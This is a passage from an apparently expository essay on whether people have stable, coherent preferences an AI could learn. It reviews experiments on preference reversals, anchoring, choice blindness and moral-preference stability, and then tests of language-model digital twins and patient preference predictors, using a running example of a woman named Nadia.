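In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the safe bet and the long shot in each of six such pairs. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from the same ranking, a student who chose the safe bet should have asked more for it. But 127 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet, and 144 never did. Carelessness would have produced more reversals of both kinds. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences as strongly when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

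Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The amounts people could win affected only their prices, and the amounts they could lose affected only their choices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still asked more for the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When they asked whether he was satisfied with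 his bids and choices, he said yes.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979. One possible explanation they listed was that the experimenters were psychologists. In their first experiment, people who chose the safe bet reversed 56% of the time when nothing was at stake and 70% of the time when they played for money.

Such a person seems easy to exploit with a money pump, a series of trades that he accepts one by one but that leaves him poorer. Suppose he would buy or sell the long shot for $7 and the safe bet for $4, but would rather play the safe bet. A trader buys his safe bet for $4, sells him the long shot for $7, and then lets him swap the long shot for the safe bet. He now has the same bet he started with and $3 less. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tried this on people in 1990, most of them stopped reversing their preferences after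 a few rounds.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in the same year that only about a tenth of reversals involved a real cycle. They offered people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Someone who had priced the long shot at $7 would often choose $5 over it. His choices were consistent with one another but not with his price. An AI that relied on people's choices would usually find a ranking of the bets, but an AI that combined their choices with their prices might not.

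### Prices that start from a random number

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of anchoring comes from an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003). The researchers asked 55 students whether they would buy various goods at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose last two digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

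Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The random number affected how much they would pay, but they still ranked the goods sensibly, a pattern Ariely and colleagues called *coherent arbitrariness*.

Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little anchoring in similar tasks. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) found none in a large sample of people who priced a bottle of wine and could see that the number was random. So a gap as large as $56 against $16 is probably not typical.

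Even a weak effect of this kind would matter for Nadia, because the two readings of her driving differ in how much she values her life relative to her time. On both readings she wants to live and to be home early, but on one, her death is ten times as great a loss relative to half an hour at home as it is on the other. If people make up such amounts from whatever number is in front of them, Nadia may have no settled exchange rate between safety and time for an AI to discover.

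### Reasons for choices nobody made

Chater's claim that people invent their motives when asked draws on experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. In 2005 they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, some of which mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

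In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions, which one might expect people to know better than their preference between two strangers' faces seen for a few seconds. They gave 160 people a questionnaire with a hidden flap that reversed the meaning of two of the statements people had just rated. When the experimenters went back over the answers with them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed opinions as their own, and many argued for it.

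These experiments are a problem for an AI that learns what Nadia wants by asking her to explain her choices, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that she had the motive it describes. They don't show that the original choice was arbitrary, since someone can prefer one face, forget which it was, and then be wrong about why they chose it. In a later experiment, people who had received the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the pair again, so explaining the choice may have helped to form the preference.

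### The same patients on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each person answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

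Three of the repeated questions were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them more than 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. On the hard questions, people strayed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time.

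Haste does not seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern. Close decisions explain more of it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' weighted totals were close.

We would expect this of someone with settled wants who chooses a little erratically. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a person who scores one patient 2 units above the other chooses that patient with probability e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or about 88% of the time. Her choices could keep varying this way for years without any change in what she wants.

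Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found evidence that some people do change. They repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions, and answers to the same question changed 6–20% of the time on average. They also built a separate model of each person from each session. Two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Random slips would also make the models disagree, but by the same amount whether the sessions were two days apart or ten.

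Some participants came to rely more on the detail they already cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become tired and stopped reading the other details. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that it often can't tell from a record of choices which has happened.

People's own reasoning can sometimes change what they say they want. In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether dependents should count after being asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but noticed while comparing two patients that it might indicate how good the patient's life would be. It would be odd to call this noise, but it is hard to say whether this person discovered an existing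 want or formed a new one.

### Whether people correct themselves

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once made a choice that broke one of his own rules. When he noticed, he reversed the choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same.

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered 110 people, mostly students, a set of consistency rules that could be used to make choices for them. Around 85% accepted each rule. About 11% accepted an opposite rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A". The participants then chose among lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed people each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and let them change the rule, the choices, both or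 neither.

| Rule | Times broken | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| A third option should not change which of two you prefer | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take the lottery with the better chances of a large prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule. This suggests that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, and that people's preferences become more coherent once someone points out the mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up, which gave 500 people a more complicated rule about mixing lotteries, gives this less support. Those who broke the rule changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, but those who had accepted its perverse opposite changed their choices to fit that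 one just as often. Some of them may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much of the original result holds up. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people consider it a mistake to break a rule only when the rule is transitivity or the one about a third option. They suspect that people may not recognise when they break the more complicated rules.

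Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the perverse rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look better than they are. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. Of the violations they could classify clearly, nearly 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the rule. More people broke transitivity on purpose than by mistake.

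The reason Herweg and colleagues had in mind was regret. In one example, a single draw decides what both lotteries pay. Both pay €30 with a probability of 20%, but the first pays €9 with a probability of 42% and the second with a probability of 38%. The first is therefore better by the last rule in the table. But in a fifth of the draws the first pays nothing while the second would have paid €30, and some people would hate to see that happen.

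Someone who chooses the second lottery for this reason isn't necessarily confused. She considers winning nothing after just missing €30 worse than simply winning nothing, and a ranking that treats these as different outcomes can be consistent. An interpreter could make almost any choice look consistent this way, so it helps that people themselves give regret as a reason. Without some such limit, we would return to the account on which Nadia wants only to do whatever she does.

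### Values that last for years

Psychologists who study broad values find more stability than those who study bets. They ask people how important security, achievement, tradition and helping others are to them, then ask again later. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed about 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people who cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end.

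This is evidence that something in a person lasts, though what lasts is rather vague. Two people can both rate family and achievement as very important for thirty years while one turns down every promotion that would mean moving and the other accepts them all. The questionnaires also compare people with one another, so a value that became more important to everyone by the same amount would look perfectly stable.

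Experiments by Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor, had helped show that people are drawn to the middle option in a set. In 2008 he argued that researchers had taken such findings too far. Many of them held that people construct most of their preferences when they have to choose. Simonson thought people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone asks about them and may concern things they have never tried. A hotel guest might choose a "medium" pillow only because the list also includes "soft" and "firm", but how well she sleeps on it depends on her neck rather than the list.

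An experiment that records only a guest's choice of pillow will find a constructed preference, while one that also records how she slept may find an inherent one. Nadia's preference for the train when she sees the accident figures first may also be constructed. Asking whether she would be content after six months of taking the train is more like asking how the guest slept, and the answer is closer to what an AI serving her would need to know. But people adapt, so she might be content after six months of either option.

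### The inner rational agent

Economists disagree about how to judge what is good for someone whose choices are inconsistent. One approach treats the inconsistencies as errors that hide the person's true preferences. In a 2004 model of addiction by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, cues associated with a drug can put a person into a "hot" state in which she takes it regardless of what she prefers.

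In 2009 Bernheim and Rangel proposed a method that does not assume hidden preferences. It counts one option as better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. This relation cannot be circular. If the train were better than the car, the move better than the train, and the car better than the move, Nadia could not choose any of the three when offered all of them, because a better one would always be available, yet she has to choose one.

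The method leaves some pairs of options unranked when a person's choices between them are inconsistent. If Nadia takes the train when she sees the accident figures first and the car when she sees the timetable first, the method ranks neither above the other, though it still ranks both above prison. The more ways of presenting the options we consider, the fewer pairs the method can rank, so Bernheim and Rangel allow us to discard choices made under a misunderstanding. Their example is an American visitor to London who wants to cross the road safely but looks left and steps in front of traffic coming from the right.

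Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) accept that there are mistakes like this but doubt that correcting them will usually reveal a consistent set of preferences. They think many economists imagine an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He has made no error of reasoning that we could correct, and even with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, he might still want whichever he saw first.

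Evidence about self-correction bears on this dispute because a person with an inner rational agent should correct an inconsistency when someone points it out. People sometimes do this when their choices violate transitivity, but many keep their inconsistent choices even after someone has explained the inconsistency. They may have other reasons for their choices, as Herweg and colleagues think, or may not have understood the rule, as Bayle and colleagues suggest. Infante and colleagues seem to be right about the man in the cafeteria, and an AI that claimed to know whether he *really* wanted the cake would be making it up.

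### Gaps and hard choices

A person's preferences can have gaps without contradicting one another. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish a gap from an inconsistency, because they force people to choose. Someone who thinks neither patient has the better claim to the kidney, but has to name one, may name the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) let some people pay a small cost to put off a choice between real goods. When these people did choose, they were generally more consistent than people who had to choose every time. Forcing people to choose therefore probably creates some of the apparent inconsistency.

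Philosophers look for gaps with the *small-improvement test*, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies to AI. If Nadia is torn between moving and staying, and an extra £100 for moving leaves her still torn, she does not value the two equally. The same reasoning showed a gap between the car and the move.

We could measure the gap by changing the amount of money offered. If Nadia would definitely move for £6,000, and would definitely stay if offered £5,000 to stay, the gap is £11,000 wide. But her choices alone would not be enough to measure it, because someone with no gap could also seem unmoved by a small improvement. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person for whom two options were exactly equal would take a slightly improved one (by 0.1 units, say) only 52.5% of the time. An AI would have to ask Nadia whether she was torn or just didn't mind either way.

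Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that options like these can be compared, though some philosophers conclude that they can't. Her argument starts with a dreadful version of the move, in which Nadia has no job and a flat above a nightclub. This is clearly worse than staying, so the two can be compared. The dreadful version could then be improved by £100 at a time until it is as good as the actual move. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can't make comparable options incomparable, so the actual move must also be comparable with staying. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

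The weak step is the claim about small improvements. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but enough grains make one. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better" is vague in such cases, so there is no sharp point at which the improved move becomes better than staying. Others think there is a sharp point but nobody knows where it is. Only on this last view could an AI discover that the move was better or worse for Nadia all along. On the other views, "neither" is a complete answer.

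Many AI systems couldn't give that answer. Wang describes two standard ways for an AI to pursue several objectives. The first gives each objective a weight and adds up the scores, which always produces a winner or a tie, so it treats Nadia as having no gaps. The second lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Nadia's list would include both staying and moving. But if the choice were between preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake, the list would include both of those too, because the cake is better in one respect, so this method can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. A language model can describe Nadia's choice as hard, though Wang doubts that this fits the way philosophers usually think about hard choices.

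Wang and Chang both think that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and so form a new preference without learning any new facts. If Nadia decides that she is someone who stays near her friends, that decision may itself make staying better for her. Wang thinks an AI would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and that the downsides of letting it do so are hard to assess. The AI could just pick one if the choice were between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. But few people would want it to choose at random for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who had to decide between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother.

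### From bets to a whole life

Researchers who study inconsistency choose questions that are likely to produce it. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets that were worth nearly the same, Nielsen and Rehbeck used lotteries that had led people to choose inconsistently before, and Boerstler and colleagues picked some patients because people would disagree about them. This is a good way to learn how people decide, but a poor way to estimate how much of what they want is coherent, because it overrepresents hard comparisons. Most pairs of things that could happen to Nadia are as unequal as driving to work and going to prison.

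Inconsistency can also affect important choices, such as whether to save for retirement. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had been asked to opt in. It is unlikely that the two groups wanted such different retirements. Many of them may never have made up their minds, or may have put off returning the form.

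Consistency in small choices would not show that a person's desires for her whole life fit together either. Someone could answer every question about bets and kidneys the same way for years, and also have settled desires to live near her mother, to work abroad, and to have children while she is young. No experiment with pairs of lotteries would reveal that she can't have all three, and she may find out only when she gets a job offer from another country.

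What Nadia does then is hard to study. Boerstler and colleagues could repeat a question about the same two patients up to twenty times because the patients were imaginary and the answers changed nothing. Nadia can move to the other city and later come back, but by then some of her old friends will have moved away, so she will not face the same choice again.

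## Whether AI systems predict what a person wants better than people do

Nadia will face this choice about moving only once, but she can answer the same survey twice, and an AI can try to predict her answers. Most recent tests of this kind use a *digital twin*, a language model that is given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. The easiest standard for a twin to beat is the answer most people give, which can be looked up without knowing Nadia. Another is a friend's or relative's guess. The hardest in common use is Nadia's own answer to the same question on another day.

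### Allowing for people who change their answers

People sometimes change their answers because they are torn or make a mistake, so even a very good twin of Nadia would get some of her answers wrong. Researchers often allow for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a twin matches 68% of Nadia's answers, and she repeats 80% of them when she retakes the survey, the twin's adjusted accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

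Much of this 85% may come from matching common answers rather than from anything specific to Nadia, so it should not be read as the share of what there is to know about her. If the most common answer to each question matched hers 60% of the time, a list of those answers would score 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The adjusted score also doesn't show which answers the twin got right. Out of 100 questions, a twin that matches 68 of the 80 on which Nadia is consistent and none of the 20 on which she wavers scores 0.85, and so does a twin that matches 52 of the 80 and 16 of the 20.

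A twin can also score above 1. Suppose Nadia has a 90% chance of saying yes each time she answers a certain question. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A twin that always says yes is right 90% of the time, so its adjusted accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. It predicts her answer better than her previous answer does, but it relies only on the fact that she usually says yes, which Nadia also knows. So a score above 1 would not show that an AI knew what she wanted better than she did.

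### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the figure of 0.85 well known. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model matched 68.9% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.3% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an adjusted accuracy of about 0.85. When the model knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics, its adjusted accuracy was 0.71.

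A 2026 revision of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds twins that also have the person's answers to other survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers on another day | 79.5% | 1 |

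Demographic details improved accuracy by about one percentage point. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and using the person's own retest answers, so these twins' predictions reflected some differences between individuals.

Park and colleagues also checked this by comparing each twin with the same model given no information about the person. Twins given only demographic details matched this default model 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched the default model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

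Some of what the twins learned was fairly mundane. The interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Predicting that answer correctly is useful in a survey but shows no insight into what the student wants.

The twins were worse at predicting how participants would play five games for money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the revised study was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever information the twin had. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Adding interviews and surveys made the twins somewhat worse at predicting which participants would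 choose higher amounts. Park and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of themselves may not reveal how they respond when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin based on Nadia's description of herself as generous might wrongly predict how much she gives towards a colleague's leaving present.

### Falling back on the average

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and economic preferences, and each twin received all of one person's answers. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

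Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure favors answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a twin that always answered 4 would be off by 12/7 of a point on average and would score 0.71. The correlations in the table instead measure how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

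| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Full twins, built from hundreds of a person's answers, were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated slightly better with people's real ones. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Only the full twins get the order right, but both kinds are off by one point for each person.

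Twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and when they differed from people's answers, they often differed in the same direction. For instance, twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of their human counterparts. If Nadia's twin and her sister's twin both give answers that favor such hiring, but neither woman favors it, the opinion probably comes from the model.

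These results are much less encouraging than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured different things. The questions probably matter too, since a two-hour interview about someone's life covers much of the same ground as a general social survey, whereas most of the new studies asked about things the participants had never discussed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that the relevance of the data mattered more than its quantity. Twins given only information closely related to a person's personality predicted her answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well as twins given everything.

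Twins also do better when they are given a person's earlier answers to the same kind of question. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings that 301 young smokers gave to ten messages meant to help them quit. The twins were given seven of each smoker's ratings and predicted the other three. They predicted 45–49% of these exactly on a five-point scale, about 12 percentage points more than language models without the earlier ratings. Part of this gain may come from learning that a smoker gives every message top marks, which is little help in predicting which message would help him. But even a modest improvement is useful to someone choosing which messages to send.

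A twin with records of forty journeys Nadia had booked would therefore probably predict the next one well. It would have much less evidence about whether she would be happy in another city, because she has never lived anywhere else.

### Twins that make too few mistakes

Twins are also often more sensible than the people they model. Zhang and Ma gave twins a problem about vaccination in which refusing exposes someone to a greater risk than accepting. About 45% of people typically refuse, apparently because causing harm seems worse to them than allowing it. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, depending on which of five models they were built on. Twins built on one model also showed almost no anchoring. When asked to estimate the number of African countries after seeing an irrelevant number, they correctly answered 54 in 99.95% of cases.

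Such a twin is a poor guide to a person's idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she reasoned better. Correcting her estimate of the number of African countries is harmless, because everyone would accept the correction. But someone who refuses the vaccine may have thought carefully and hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The twin, which makes the same correction for nearly everyone, removes her objection along with other people's confusion, and so wrongly predicts what she will say.

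### Computers, friends and personality

In the best-known comparison between a computer and a person's friends, published in 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used people's Facebook likes to predict their scores on a personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for a Facebook friend's judgements. With about 300 likes, the computer did about as well as a husband or wife.

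The computer had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of other people which likes go with which answers to that questionnaire. The friends had only their impression of the person. Youyou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also predicting things outside the questionnaire, such as drug use and health. The computer's personality judgements predicted these better than friends' judgements did, and in some cases better than people's own questionnaire scores. This shows that a computer's judgement of someone can sometimes predict a fact about her better than her own description of herself does. But nobody can separately check what a person wants overall, as they can check whether he takes drugs.

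This success does not automatically carry over to language models. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4, posts by people from the same Facebook project and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. Reading the posts did not consistently help, and reading more of them did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. At the extremes, they often gave middling answers, or did well at one end and badly at the other. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the study shows why a good average can be misleading. A model that described everyone as fairly sociable would be right about most people but wrong about those who are very unsociable.

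### What an unconscious patient would choose

A friend's mistaken judgment of someone's personality has few consequences, but a relative's judgment can determine whether doctors try to restart the heart of a patient who cannot speak. Medical ethicists call a decision based on what the patient would have chosen *substituted judgment*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that the main alternative is to do what is best for the patient. Most American states tell doctors to ask a relative or someone the patient chose, and to follow that person's substituted judgment.

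*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies of how often these *surrogates* are right, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and doctors did worse. In the dementia-related studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

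Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the patient and that a stranger could learn from opinion polls. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. They tested the rule on the scenarios for which they had enough information, which were probably easier than average. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

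Someone can predict a person's choices accurately without knowing anything about that person. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients chose the drug, so a stranger who guessed "drug" every time would have been right more often.

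The statistic *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. The surrogates also predicted the drug 97.5% of the time, so matching their predictions to patients at random would have made them right 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Kappa divides their improvement on this figure by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In a scenario about joining one kind of drug trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did slightly worse than random matching.

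*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin toss, the claim is wrong, because surrogates' 68% accuracy is well above 50%. But it is close to true for some of the stroke scenarios once we account for how common each answer was.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking to family helps surrogates predict what a person wants. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussions about end-of-life care may not make surrogates much more accurate, and only seem to make them less likely to say they don't know. A 1994 study of 50 pairs, one of the dementia studies, found that surrogates were more accurate if the pair had talked before. What they talked about may matter. If Nadia's father has only said "I wouldn't want to be a burden," she can't tell from that whether he would accept two weeks on a ventilator.

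Machine learning models have predicted at least one medical preference better than people's partners did. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a test with 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey on ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and the third also used information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

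The demographic model had almost no information about the people whose answers it predicted, yet it was more accurate than their partners. As with the simple rule, this result reflects the partners' poor predictions as much as the model's ability. The test also covered only one yes-or-no question, and a model could do fairly well on it by learning which kinds of people usually say yes.

### Objections to using the predictions

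In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use surveys of similar people to predict what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient as an individual, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that decisions should reflect a patient's own values, not the statistics of his group. Suppose 80% of retired men with the same education as Nadia's father refuse a ventilator, and a computer therefore predicts that he would too. The prediction may be correct, but whoever relies on it knows only what men like him tend to want.

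Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained on his own data, which might include his messages or earlier medical decisions. They had no complete, formally tested prototype when they published. Their critics doubt that such models are accurate enough, and point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to wording, and that only experiments can show whether people or models are worse in this respect. One alternative the critics propose is a system that finds what the patient said on the subject and leaves his relatives to weigh it.

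Personal data would not remove every bias. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. This reflects both cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained on these orders might infer that a patient wanted every possible treatment, when he had refused to sign one only because he thought doctors would use it as an excuse to neglect him. This is the usual problem with revealed preferences, and here a mistake could mean weeks of treatment that he never wanted.

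Relatives may also not want a predictor to replace them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but surrogates generally wanted to decide for themselves how to use the result. The other five would not use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction would not have helped them.

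Nobody can fully check these predictions when the patient can't answer. Earp and colleagues note that he may have left no record of his wishes and may die without ever being able to state them. If he recovers, the illness may have changed him, so his answer may differ from the one he would have given before it. They recommend testing predictors on healthy people with imaginary scenarios, which is how researchers test surrogates. But people's preferences can change as they become ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A predictor that was always right about what Nadia's father said at 60 could still be wrong about what he would choose at 75.

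### Predicting a considered judgement

People gave most of the answers in these studies within a few seconds. What a person wants overall should be closer to what she would endorse after careful thought, and there is much less research on predicting that.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) comes closer to testing this than a survey does. Fifteen people trained an AI agent to represent them in decisions about their future medical care. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87%, and nine of them revised their preferences during the exercise. Those revisions may be a sign of good deliberation, since people often find out what they think by arguing with a draft. But people can agree with an agent that hasn't predicted what they want. Some of the 65 agreements may have been like those in the experiment by Hall and colleagues, where people accepted reversed opinions as their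 own. The revisions, too, could be either discoveries or the result of the agent's influence.

A stricter test would have the AI record its prediction before the person began to deliberate, and keep it from her until she had finished. Researchers would also need to vary how people deliberated. Suppose 200 people considered a move like Nadia's, and half heard the argument for moving first while the other half heard the argument for staying first. If 70 of the first hundred decided to move and only 30 of the second hundred did, the order would have changed many of their decisions. An AI that knew which argument each person heard first, and nothing else about them, could predict their considered judgements correctly 70% of the time.

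### What a more capable AI could add

Better models have so far helped only a little. The 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict people's answers from their interviews, and matched 68.9% of them. The revised version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, matched 69.4%. The comparison is rough, because the retest figures also differ between the two versions. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the match by another 3.4 points, far more than changing the model did. Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

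This suggests that twins' accuracy is limited mainly by a lack of information about the person. Present models may also miss much of what the interviews contain. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so either the rest was repetitive or the model could not use it. A superintelligent AI might notice things in two hours of conversation that no present model does. It might also have years of Nadia's messages, purchases and journeys. Relatives' predictions are not hard to beat, so it would be surprising if such an AI could not predict her answers better than her sister can. The results from the games played for money suggest that it may be harder to predict what she does when she has to give something up.

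None of this would show that Nadia had a settled want for the AI to know. An AI that had seen her diary might predict her decision about moving before she had made it. A low score would not show that she lacked a settled want, because the AI might be missing something about her.

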